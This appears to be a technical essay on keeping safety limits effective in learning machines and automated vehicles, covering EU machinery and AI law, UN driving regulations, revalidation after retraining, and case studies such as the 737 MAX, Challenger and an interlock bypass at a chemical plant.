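| The software starts treating people as near at 0.8 metres instead of 1 | Barred, although the speed limit hasn't moved |
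| An operator lowers the limit to 100 mm/s | Usually allowed, unless workers begin reaching past the slow arm |
| The software learns to lift 20 kg boxes instead of 10 kg, at the same speed | Unclear, because the arm hits harder and may take longer to stop |
| The software changes its routes and triggers the speed limiter seven times as often | Unclear, because no limit has moved but the demand rate has |

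The last two rows are the difficult cases. In both, the software has changed something other than the floor, but the change makes the floor less protective or more heavily used. A strict inspector could call each change a modified rule that could lead to a hazardous situation. A manufacturer could answer that the safety function has not changed.

The manufacturer can settle most of this in advance by listing every adjustable setting, including box weight and detection distance, in the risk assessment with its permitted range, and blocking everything outside those ranges. Anyone who wants to add a setting would then have to justify it. An inspector could still disagree with a range, but the dispute would be about a specific number rather than the meaning of "could".

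### Records and outside assessment

Section 1.2.1 sets two retention periods. The machine must keep a log of interventions, and of each version of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale, for five years after the upload. A machine that learns must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and keep that data for one year after collecting it. The stated purpose of both records is to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies.

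One year of records is short for spotting drift. If the arm's usual speed near people starts at 120 mm/s and rises by 2% a month, it reaches 245 mm/s after three years, still under the 250 mm/s limit. The last year of records shows a rise of only 27%. Keeping a monthly summary for the life of the machine would cost almost nothing, and it is best to treat the legal periods as minimums.

Most manufacturers of machinery may assess their own products. Annex I, Part A lists the exceptions, which include safety components that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to carry out a safety function, and machines with such a system built in. For these, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. The European Commission can add a category to Part A on grounds that include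 uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk of a new technology, which describes machine learning fairly well.

The list gives designers a reason to keep the safety floor outside the learning software. If the software only picks routes and a conventional speed monitor enforces the 250 mm/s limit, the software has no safety function and the machine avoids this category. The machine falls into the category if it uses a neural network to detect whether a person is near.

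### Feedback loops and the AI Act

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by the consultancy IBF Solutions, explains that the published text gave 14 January until a correction in July 2023 changed the date. A 2024 amendment added emergency procedures that let a member state authorise machines needed in a declared crisis before a notified body has assessed them.

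Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment published on 24 July 2026, exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI, reflecting those of the AI Act, to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, for up to a year and a half, learning machines will have to meet section 1.2.1 as it stands.

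The provisions that the Commission has to reflect include Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loop with suitable mitigation.

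Suppose the robot arm learns how close it may pass to people by recording every pass that nobody stops. It passes at 60 cm, nobody presses the stop button, and it tries 58 cm. Workers who dislike this step back, and the software records the empty space as room it can use, so the arm's own behaviour has changed the data it learns from. A fixed minimum of 50 cm stops this process after five steps, but the arm then passes people at 50 cm all day.

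Article 15 goes further than a safety floor because it requires the developer to weaken the feedback loop itself. The software could, for example, ignore any pass during which a person moved away. But the article sets no limit of its own, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as measures that developers may use. It is also uncertain how far the article covers physical control, because "biased outputs" fits a credit score more obviously than a robot's path. The Commission could clarify this when it rewrites the requirement for machinery.

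### Standards for AI in safety functions

European manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that meets one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. IBF Solutions reports that the EU plans a separate request for standards on machinery with AI. Until those exist, high-risk AI in machinery will be presumed to meet the AI requirements if it meets the AI Act's own harmonised standards.

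Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions that depend on control systems working correctly. Its general standard, IEC 61508, is older than modern machine learning. The 2010 edition uses four safety integrity levels to grade how reliable a protective function has to be, and it recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) was the first international document devoted to AI in functional safety. As a technical report, it gives guidance but contains no requirements that anyone can be certified against. It classifies AI by how designers use it, ranging from AI that makes decisions inside the safety function to AI separated so well that it can't affect the function. Between these is AI that sits outside the safety function but still influences it, for instance by changing the demand rate. The route-finding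 software in the robot example belongs in this middle group, though its influence is easy to overlook because it never changes the limit.

According to the report, existing safety standards may be enough for a small AI model that engineers can inspect completely, but a large neural network needs additional methods, and for some technology no adequate methods are known. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Neither document is a harmonised standard, so following them is good evidence of care but does not create the legal presumption of conformity.

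### A safety case for automated driving

Cars come under different law. In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on systems that do all the driving: UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which also recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to put into national law.

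UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that Regulation 185 was expected to take effect in about a month. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of them object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it takes effect no earlier than late January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), both texts rely more on three things than on strict tests with pass marks:

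- A safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development until the cars leave service. Auditors check it.
- A safety case for the driving system.
- In-service monitoring, with reports to the authorities on safety-relevant events.

Manufacturers also have to fit a data recorder, and to show that their simulations are credible enough to count as evidence.

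For the following gap, a safety case could start with the claim that the car will not hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle brakes at up to 8 m/s². The argument would be that the braking formula gives a safe gap, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², and that a safety filter keeps the car at least that far back. As evidence, the manufacturer would submit brake tests on worn tyres, measured response times, and simulated and real cut-ins. Monitoring would then check whether cars on the road achieve 6 m/s². An assessor can challenge any part of this case, starting with the braking figures.

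### Following distance without a number

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, found that the draft global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, so it had no minimum following gap in seconds. The drafters set a few values before adoption. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of late amendments, lists a deceleration of 4 m/s², but this is for falling back to a safer state when the car can't continue, not for how closely it follows other vehicles.

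A manufacturer has to derive the following gap from general duties. The car's driving "shall not cause a collision", it has to obey local traffic rules, and it must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The traffic rules give engineers a number to program only where national law sets a minimum distance, rather than just requiring a sufficient one.

Manufacturers can interpret the comparison with a human driver in different ways. In dense motorway traffic the most common gap is about 0.9 seconds, while driving instructors commonly teach two seconds. A manufacturer could defend either gap as what competent people do, though the word "careful" fits the longer one better. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposed explanation under which manufacturers describe how they apply the comparison, and no single approach is presumed better. Two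 companies could therefore get approval with quite different floors.

Earlier European drafting was no more precise. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes a draft that required a car to leave "sufficient space" to avoid a collision with the vehicle in front, and allowed temporary shortfalls when another vehicle cut in. Regulation 157 has the same structure but specifies numerical values.

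The gap may return as something regulators monitor. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of safety indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, the indicator ranks the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. Distance scores well partly because any rear-end crash ends with a distance of zero. How much this raises the score depends on how long before impact the researchers measured. Even so, the result gives manufacturers a reason to record the gap, whether or not the regulation sets a minimum.

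### Whether a safety case can hold a floor

Carmakers and consumer advocates told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that the draft needed objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most manufacturers selling in the United States, wrote that "Process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor" and that nobody can yet measure the competent human driver. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent review a safety case could become "a documentation exercise", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough.

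The Alliance and Consumer Reports want different remedies. The Alliance asks for measurable performance tests, dislikes detailed rules on how companies work, and doubts that outside review removes the subjectivity. It would also replace the ban on causing collisions with a standard based on unreasonable risk, since sensors can be blocked and other drivers are unpredictable. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to verify each safety case, and existing vehicle standards to stay in force alongside it. The disagreement is sharper under US law because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a safety case might not be read by anyone outside the company until something has gone wrong.

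The Alliance is right that a good process doesn't guarantee a good limit. A company can run a good safety management system and still assume that its brakes deliver 7 m/s² when they deliver 6. But the Alliance's own proposal would take years, because the scenario tests it asks for don't exist yet, and "unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure than a careful driver. In the meantime, independent review seems the more useful of the two demands, though it won't work everywhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching provision for assessing them, so an assessor might have nothing to check them against.

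Numerical limits set in law can fail too. Germany's old 50.2-hertz rule for rooftop solar systems was clear and easy to test, but it put the grid at risk. A legal minimum also tends to become the setting everyone uses, and changing it takes years of negotiation.

For a limit as measurable as the following gap, the law should set a minimum, and a safety case should be able to require a longer gap but never allow a shorter one. Regulation 157 already combines its table with a collision-avoidance requirement in much the same way, and a manufacturer seeking approval under Regulation 185 could adopt that table voluntarily. National rules may also supply some of the missing requirements. China told a UN session in January 2026 that its own regulation would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721, applies to new vehicle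 types from July 2027. The United States, by contrast, is relying on voluntary guidance for now. NHTSA is updating that guidance and will take comments on it until July 2027.

The case for a fixed minimum following gap is strongest where a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. Such a network may have no code for the gap and no table of preferences that an assessor could read. Japan has noted that it is difficult to see how these systems decide, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan also reported a common view among governments and companies that Regulation 185 generally applies to these systems. If it does, a separate filter that enforces a stated minimum gap would be one of the few parts of the safety case that an assessor could check line by line.

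## Revalidating the limit after retraining, updates and changes of use

An assessor approves a safety filter for the car as it is that day. A year later, the same model may have a retrained planner, a different radar and buyers in colder countries. Its minimum gap may no longer prevent the collisions it used to prevent, even though the number has not changed. Revalidation means showing again that a limit still protects against its hazard. A manufacturer should write down in advance which events require revalidation, because once a change is ready to ship, everybody involved has a reason to call it minor.

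| Trigger | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the controller | How often it reaches the floor, how often it triggers the filter, how fast and how hard it acts |
| A supplier changes a sensor, a brake part or the computer | The error allowance and the response time behind the floor |
| The product reaches new users or places | Loads, road grip, other drivers' habits, national minimum distances |
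| The range of a setting widens | Every combination of settings that a user can now reach |
| A fixed period passes | All the assumptions, including those that nobody thinks have changed |

The fixed period is there for changes that have no date, such as traffic that gets a little denser every year.

### Why an unchanged number can stop protecting

Suppose a manufacturer sets the floor at 1.4 seconds. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gave 1.35 seconds at 100 km/h for a car that responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² before responding, and then brakes at 6 m/s² behind a car that brakes at up to 8 m/s². The table changes one of these figures at a time.

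| What has changed | Gap the formula now requires (s) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.35 |
| The new controller accelerates at up to 5 m/s² | 1.54 |
| A larger neural network adds 0.2 seconds to the response | 1.67 |
| Cars ahead can brake at up to 10 m/s² | 1.70 |
| The car's own brakes deliver only 5 m/s² | 1.86 |

After any of these changes, a car following at 1.4 seconds could hit the car ahead in an emergency stop. The changes in the acceleration and response-time rows can happen without new hardware, so developers who think retraining only adjusts driving style can easily miss them. The manufacturer's own tests wouldn't reveal the change in the fourth row, because it happens in other people's cars.

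Retraining can also weaken the protection without affecting the formula at all, by raising the demand rate on the emergency braking.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing raised a limit on the 737 MAX's MCAS software during development without redoing all of the analysis behind it. MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail), later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The original design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at higher speeds, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. That limit was a safety floor because it bounded what MCAS could do if a sensor gave it false readings.

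In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, test pilots found that it handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. The redesign also reduced the sensor inputs that MCAS relied on, according to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*. The certified version used a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

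An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the expansion to low speeds. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* quotes an FAA spokesman as saying that the change had not triggered an additional safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency considered to be high-speed cruise. This reasoning treats high-speed cruise as the worst case and assumes that nothing else needs new analysis. But a larger movement at low speed, repeated because of one faulty sensor, was a different hazard. The two aircraft crashed 13 minutes and six minutes after take-off.

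Other assumptions no longer held either. The limit applied to each activation, not to the total, and MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing expected pilots to stop an unwanted movement, and recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds. At 2.5 degrees in ten seconds, the stabiliser moves about 1 degree in four seconds, which is more than the original limit allowed. A test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 found the result "catastrophic", and Boeing never gave the FAA that finding. Satcom Guru (2019), an aviation engineering blog, adds that six earlier Boeing models had a switch that stopped a runaway stabiliser when the pilot pulled back on the control column. MCAS overrode that switch, which had 60 years of good service.

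Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff did know, but that key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not (AIN, 2020). Both accounts can be true. On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

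The Inspector General's later report, which The Columbian covered, found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. A rule that reopens the safety assessment whenever a limit increases would have avoided that judgement, because applying it only requires comparing the old and new limits.

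Boeing's eventual fix made MCAS use both of the aircraft's angle sensors and added safeguards against faulty readings, according to an FAA document that the Senate Commerce Committee quotes.

### Rules that let some changes through

If every change needed a regulator's approval, companies would put off useful ones, including repairs to the protection itself. Regulators therefore let operators make some changes without approval, but they differ on which ones.

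| Regime | What the company may change alone | What needs the regulator first | Fixed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.59 | Changes that pass eight tests | Any failed test, any change to the technical specifications | Report at least every 24 months |
| US medical devices with AI | Changes listed in a plan that the regulator has reviewed | Significant changes outside the plan | None for the plan |
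| Cars under UN Regulation 156 | Updates that leave the type approval unaffected | Updates that affect it | Certificate lasts three years |
| US chemical plants | Changes that pass the plant's own written review | Nothing | Hazard analysis every five years |

The nuclear rule, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers changes to the plant, its procedures or its safety calculations. The technical specifications contain the safety limits and the settings of the automatic protection, so a plant cannot use the rule to move those. For other changes, it needs a licence amendment from the NRC if the change would do any of the following:

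- cause more than a minimal increase in how often a known accident happens, or in how likely important equipment is to malfunction
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the calculation method that the safety analysis used.

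The first three items contain two tests each, for a total of eight. A change that let a stabiliser move four times as far would probably have failed the tests on the consequences and results of a malfunction, regardless of views on cruise speeds. The rule also counts assumed operator actions and response times as part of the procedures, so a plant cannot start relying on faster reactions without evaluating the change.

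The plant still judges its own change, as Boeing did, but unlike Boeing it has to write down why the change passes, send the NRC a summary, and keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. The word "minimal" still lets small increases accumulate, because the plant compares each change with the safety report as updated, and the update includes earlier changes made under the same rule. If a plant treated a 3% increase as minimal, ten such changes would compound to 34%. This is the baseline ratchet again, and the plant can again prevent it by also comparing each change with the original value.

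In July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes to the rule as part of its licensing overhaul, described in its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The first would let a plant use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core, to show that an increase in frequency or likelihood is minimal. The NRC must already have accepted the model for another use, and the change being assessed must preserve safety margins and layers of defence. The second would let plants change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their process for checking such methods. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the commission hoped to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

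Numbers should make judgments of what is "minimal" more consistent than an engineer's opinion does. But the approach suits equipment with long failure records, such as pumps and valves. No comparable record exists for a newly retrained neural network, so a car maker that copied the proposal would have to base its calculation on a guess.

A related rule for nuclear fuel facilities includes a test that suits learning controllers better. The rule, as copied on CustomsMobile, requires a facility to get approval before it alters an item that is "the sole item preventing or mitigating" a serious accident. A filter becomes the sole item when the controller has learned to rely on it, so changes to that filter should get the strictest review.

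### Plans that approve changes in advance

The FDA lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device submit future changes for review in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. It finalised guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, set out the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The agency reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the maker can then carry out each listed change without a new application.

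For software that doses insulin, a plan might allow the company to retrain the glucose forecast on data from the same sensor. The method would specify a fixed set of test patients and require the new forecast to miss no more episodes of low blood sugar than the old one. The impact assessment would cover how doses would change if the forecast got worse for one group, such as people who exercise heavily.

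A plan permits only the changes it lists. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a decision flowchart, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Planned changes have to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan could not turn dosing software into software that diagnoses diabetes. But this condition wouldn't stop a plan from raising the maximum dose, because the intended use would stay the same. The manufacturer should therefore leave the maximum dose and the code that enforces it out of the plan.

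### Identifying the software in a car

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires road vehicle manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Intecs Solutions (2021) notes that the certificate is valid for at most three years before an extension. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must also assess whether each update, including one that a workshop installs by cable, affects an existing approval.

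The regulation also introduced an identification number, assigned by the manufacturer, for the software relevant to each approval. The manufacturer must be able to show which software versions the number covers. According to UL Solutions, inspectors can read the number from the vehicle and see the approval status of a function such as steering. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* includes a question about how a later version of the rule applies to cars already on the road. Under the proposed reading, every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update needs a number, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system.

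An investigator can use the number to establish which floor a car had on the day of a crash, provided the manufacturer stores the floor in the software that the number covers. The file of national minimum distances should be stored there too. But the number can be correct even when the floor has become too short, because the number identifies the software and gives no information about the brakes or the traffic.

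US process safety rules require plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to review changes under a written procedure before making them, except when replacing a part with an equivalent. A team must also update and revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years, even if nobody has reported a change. A controller retrained monthly would go through 60 versions in that time, so a periodic review cannot replace a check on each release. It can, however, catch problems that the separate checks missed, such as when each version moved the plant slightly closer to a setpoint.

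### Releasing a retrained controller

A developer should start by freezing the floor, the filter and its settings, and the data both use. If the controller and the filter change in the same release and interventions double, nobody can tell which change caused the increase. Boeing changed the size of the movement, the speeds at which it could occur and the sensor inputs together. If the new controller's response time or acceleration requires a longer gap, the developer should raise the floor before going further. Any proposal to lower it can wait for a separate release.

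The next step is to replay old near-limit cases, such as every recorded occasion when the filter intervened or the gap came within 0.1 seconds of the floor. The developer feeds the recorded sensor data to the new controller and compares its commands with the old ones. Once the new controller would have behaved differently, for example by braking earlier, the recorded positions no longer match what would have happened, and the developer needs a simulator. Replay also covers only near-limit cases that occurred under the old controller, so it can miss those that only the new controller would cause.

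Running the new controller in shadow mode exposes it to a wider range of situations. It receives live data in customers' cars and produces commands that the car records but does not carry out. A copy of the filter can check those commands and count how often it would have intervened. This count will probably be too low. If the old controller holds a gap of 1.8 seconds, the new one may command the car to move slightly closer every second, but the gap stays at 1.8, so the developer never sees how the new controller behaves at 1.4 seconds.

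Simulation and test drives in which the new controller actually controls the vehicle give the developer a distribution of margins to compare. In this invented example, the margin is the gap minus the 1.4-second floor. The average can hide the smallest margins, which matter most for safety.

| Margin above the floor (s) | Following time, old controller | Following time, new controller |
|---|---|---|
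| 0 to 0.1 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 38% | 24% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 35% | 30% |
| 1.0 to 1.4 | 15% | 24% |

The average margin rises slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.67 seconds, but the car spends four times as long within a tenth of a second of the floor. Reporting only the average would make the new controller look safer. Developers should also compare the controllers separately for wet roads, heavy loads and each driving profile, since a small group of trips can account for most of the increase in time near the floor.

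### How many hours a doubling takes to detect

The last step is to release the controller to a few cars, then to more, with a written rule for going back to the old version. The rule depends on counting some event, and crashes are far too rare. Suppose the developer instead counts each time the filter brakes harder than 3 m/s², which happened once per 1,000 hours of following with the old controller. The developer wants to know whether the new controller has doubled that rate.

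If the events are independent, their number $N$ follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Let $\mu$ be the number expected at the old rate. The developer looks for a threshold $c$ and a trial long enough that

$$P(N \ge c \mid \mu) \le 0.05 \quad\text{and}\quad P(N \ge c \mid 2\mu) \ge 0.90$$

The left-hand condition limits false alarms to 5%, and the right-hand one gives a 90% chance of detecting a real doubling. A threshold of 20 events with $\mu = 13$ satisfies both. The trial therefore needs 13,000 hours, and the developer withdraws the controller if 20 or more events occur.

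A shorter trial gives the developer little evidence about whether the rate has doubled. In 2,000 hours, the developer would expect two events at the old rate and four at the doubled rate. A count of three has an 18% chance at the old rate and a 20% chance at the doubled rate, so it would barely help distinguish them. By the rule of three, a short trial with no events also gives little evidence.

The required hours depend on how common the event is and how small a change needs to be detected. Detecting a doubling takes only 1,300 hours for an event that happens once per 100 hours, but 13 million for a crash that happens once per million hours. For an event that happens once per 1,000 hours, detecting a 50% increase takes about 42,000 hours.

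The stages can use different thresholds. The table assumes that each car spends an hour a day following other traffic.

| Stage | Cars | Days | Hours | Withdraw at | What the rule catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 50 | 14 | 700 | 3 events | A tenfold rise, 97% of the time |
| Wider trial | 1,000 | 13 | 13,000 | 20 events | A doubling, 90% of the time |

The small trial can only find gross faults, but it exposes few people to them. The developer can stop the wider trial at the twentieth event without raising the false-alarm rate. If the event rate has doubled, the twentieth event comes after about ten days on average. A single breach of the floor that the filter should have prevented is reason to withdraw the controller immediately.

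The calculation doesn't allow for clustering. In a real fleet, one impatient driver or one bad junction can produce several events. If they come in groups of three, the trial needs roughly three times the hours. The old rate may also have been measured in different conditions, such as summer driving. Comparing the new controller with the old one in similar cars during the same weeks removes that problem, but each group of cars then needs about 25,000 hours.

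The developer also needs to be able to roll back an update. This means keeping the old controller together with the filter settings it ran with, and checking that it can still read preferences saved by the new version. The rollback needs testing like any other update.

These two stages take 27 days, so a company that retrains its controller every week cannot run them on every version. It can retrain as often as it likes in the laboratory and release only one version in four. It should also compare every release with the same reference version. A test designed to catch a doubling will usually miss a 20% rise, and such rises can compound unnoticed if each release is compared only with the one before it.

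## Controlling waivers, bypasses and pressure to relax the limit

Even if a company checks every release carefully, its safety floor can stop working because people waive or bypass it. They may grant a formal waiver or disable a protective function, for example by switching off an interlock to get a machine started. Neither action changes the stored limit, so the number in the safety case can still look sound after the protection is gone.

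### Waivers on the Space Shuttle

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters against hot gas. From December 1982, NASA classed them as Criticality 1, its label for parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. In 1985, engineers found erosion on the second of the two rings in a nozzle joint, which meant the first had failed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the booster project manager responded that July with a launch constraint, which blocks further launches until somebody resolves the problem or lifts the constraint. The manager then waived it for six flights in a row.

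At a hearing of the Presidential Commission, investigators described the form that recorded these decisions. The form gave two reasons for the first waiver. A pressure test had confirmed the position of the second ring, and rings had survived erosion in small-scale tests. Someone had written by hand on the last page that the project manager could lift the constraint. The senior officials who certified Challenger for launch in January 1986 did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

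The evening before that launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's managers reversed the advice, an O-ring joint failed and all seven astronauts died. The failed joint relied on the same kind of seal as the nozzle joint that had prompted the constraint.

Six safe flights under waivers were poor evidence that the seals were good enough. Even if each flight had a 39% chance of disaster, all six would succeed about 5% of the time, so these flights could rule out only risks above 39%, at 95% confidence.

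In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the underlying process the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA's staff mostly followed the rules. When O-rings came back damaged, they analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and recorded the judgement, and that level of damage became the standard for the next flight. This is another moving baseline, set by engineering judgement instead of a percentage. If Vaughan is right, following procedure more strictly would not have helped much, because the procedure itself produced the drift.

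The Columbia Accident Investigation Board invited Vaughan to testify in 2003, after the loss of a second Shuttle. Foam from the fuel tank had struck Columbia's wing during launch, and managers had grown used to foam strikes on earlier flights. The board also found that NASA's list of critical items contained 4,222 whose failure could destroy the vehicle and crew, and that 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had not been reviewed for at least ten years.

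The 77% is less alarming than it looks, because NASA issued a waiver whenever it couldn't redesign or replace an item on the list. The ten-year figure is worse, because it means that more than 1,100 judgements about potentially fatal failures predated much of the Shuttle's flight experience. Reviewing all the waivers at a rate of one every working day would have taken about 13 years.

### An interlock that operators could not satisfy

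In August 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's insecticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The vessel held waste from the production of methomyl, an insecticide that releases heat as it breaks down. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with solvent, heat it to about 135°C and then feed in the waste, so that the methomyl broke down as fast as it arrived. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate and could later react all at once. An interlock therefore kept the feed valve closed until the solvent was hot enough.

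Operators told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C, so some of them bypassed the interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the required temperature, and the reaction then supplied the remaining heat. The bypass needed a password, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in.

On 28 August, the plant was restarting with a new control system and a new vessel. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock as usual, but this time they had not filled or heated the vessel first. Programmers had also left a bypass on a second interlock, which required the liquid to be circulating. Faults elsewhere in the process had raised the methomyl concentration far above its limit. When an operator started the circulation pump that evening, the contents were at 60 to 65°C. The vessel burst about four hours later.

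A bypass that allows a shortfall of 5 degrees also allows one of 70. If an analysis had shown it to be safe, lowering the setpoint to 125°C would have allowed ordinary start-ups and still kept the valve closed that night. Replacing the heater would have removed the reason for the bypass.

The plant's 2005 hazard analysis had concluded that the vessel needed no further protection, partly because the interlock was supposed to prevent a cold feed, but operators regularly switched the interlock off. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended better procedures for bypassing interlocks during start-up.

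Accounts differ on whether managers knew about the bypassing. The final report describes them as too far removed from operations to be aware of it. Earlier, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's chairman, John Bresland, testified that the practice was longstanding and that managers and engineers knew about it. Requiring a manager's signature for every bypass would have prevented this uncertainty and might have led someone to order a better heater.

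Bypasses are especially dangerous when they coincide with the conditions that the protection is there for. If $p$ is the probability that a working interlock fails on demand, and $f$ is the share of demands that arrive while it is bypassed, the overall probability of failure is

$$P = f + (1-f)\,p$$

Suppose conditions call on an interlock once every ten years and it fails on one demand in 100.

| Share of demands that arrive during a bypass | Probability that protection fails | Average time between accidents |
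|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1,000 years |
| 2% | 3.0% | 336 years |
| 10% | 10.9% | 92 years |
| 25% | 25.8% | 39 years |

An interlock bypassed for one week a year is off about 2% of the time. If that week is the annual start-up, when a quarter of the dangerous conditions occur, the bottom row applies. A plant that reports only bypass hours will therefore underestimate the risk.

### Defeated guards on factory machines

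Many factory machines have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. Workers can defeat the guard by bridging the switch or leaving a spare key in it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues investigated how often this happens in German metalworking in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006). They collected 940 general questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and safety specialists. Inspectors also completed detailed forms for 202 machines where they had found a defeated safeguard.

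The respondents estimated that, on average, nearly 37% of safeguards were permanently or temporarily out of action. These estimates are expert opinions rather than a count, and the companies' own safety specialists gave a lower figure of just under a third. Even the lower figure would mean that defeating safeguards was common.

The full German report, from the accident insurers' association DGUV, gives reasons for defeating guards. About 43% of the answers to an open question concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. Some operators of the 202 machines wanted to watch the workpiece, which the guard hid. For roughly 30% to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated a guard for set-up or automatic running, there was no safe way to do the job.

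Workers took about 12 minutes on average to defeat a guard. If a guard adds one minute to each jam and the machine jams ten times a shift, a worker who defeats it recovers those 12 minutes early in the second shift. In 69% of the cases where workers had defeated a guard for a particular task, they left it defeated during normal production.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, reports a newer survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that workers defeat the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and the rest for particular tasks. This doesn't show an improvement since 2006, because the survey covered more industries and asked about machines instead of safeguards. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. Respondents most often named troubleshooting, set-up and repair as the tasks for which people defeat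 safeguards. All three can bring hands close to moving parts, so $f$ is probably high.

The survey also compared companies where managers tolerated the practice, at least sometimes, with companies where they did not.

| | Managers tolerate it | Managers do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

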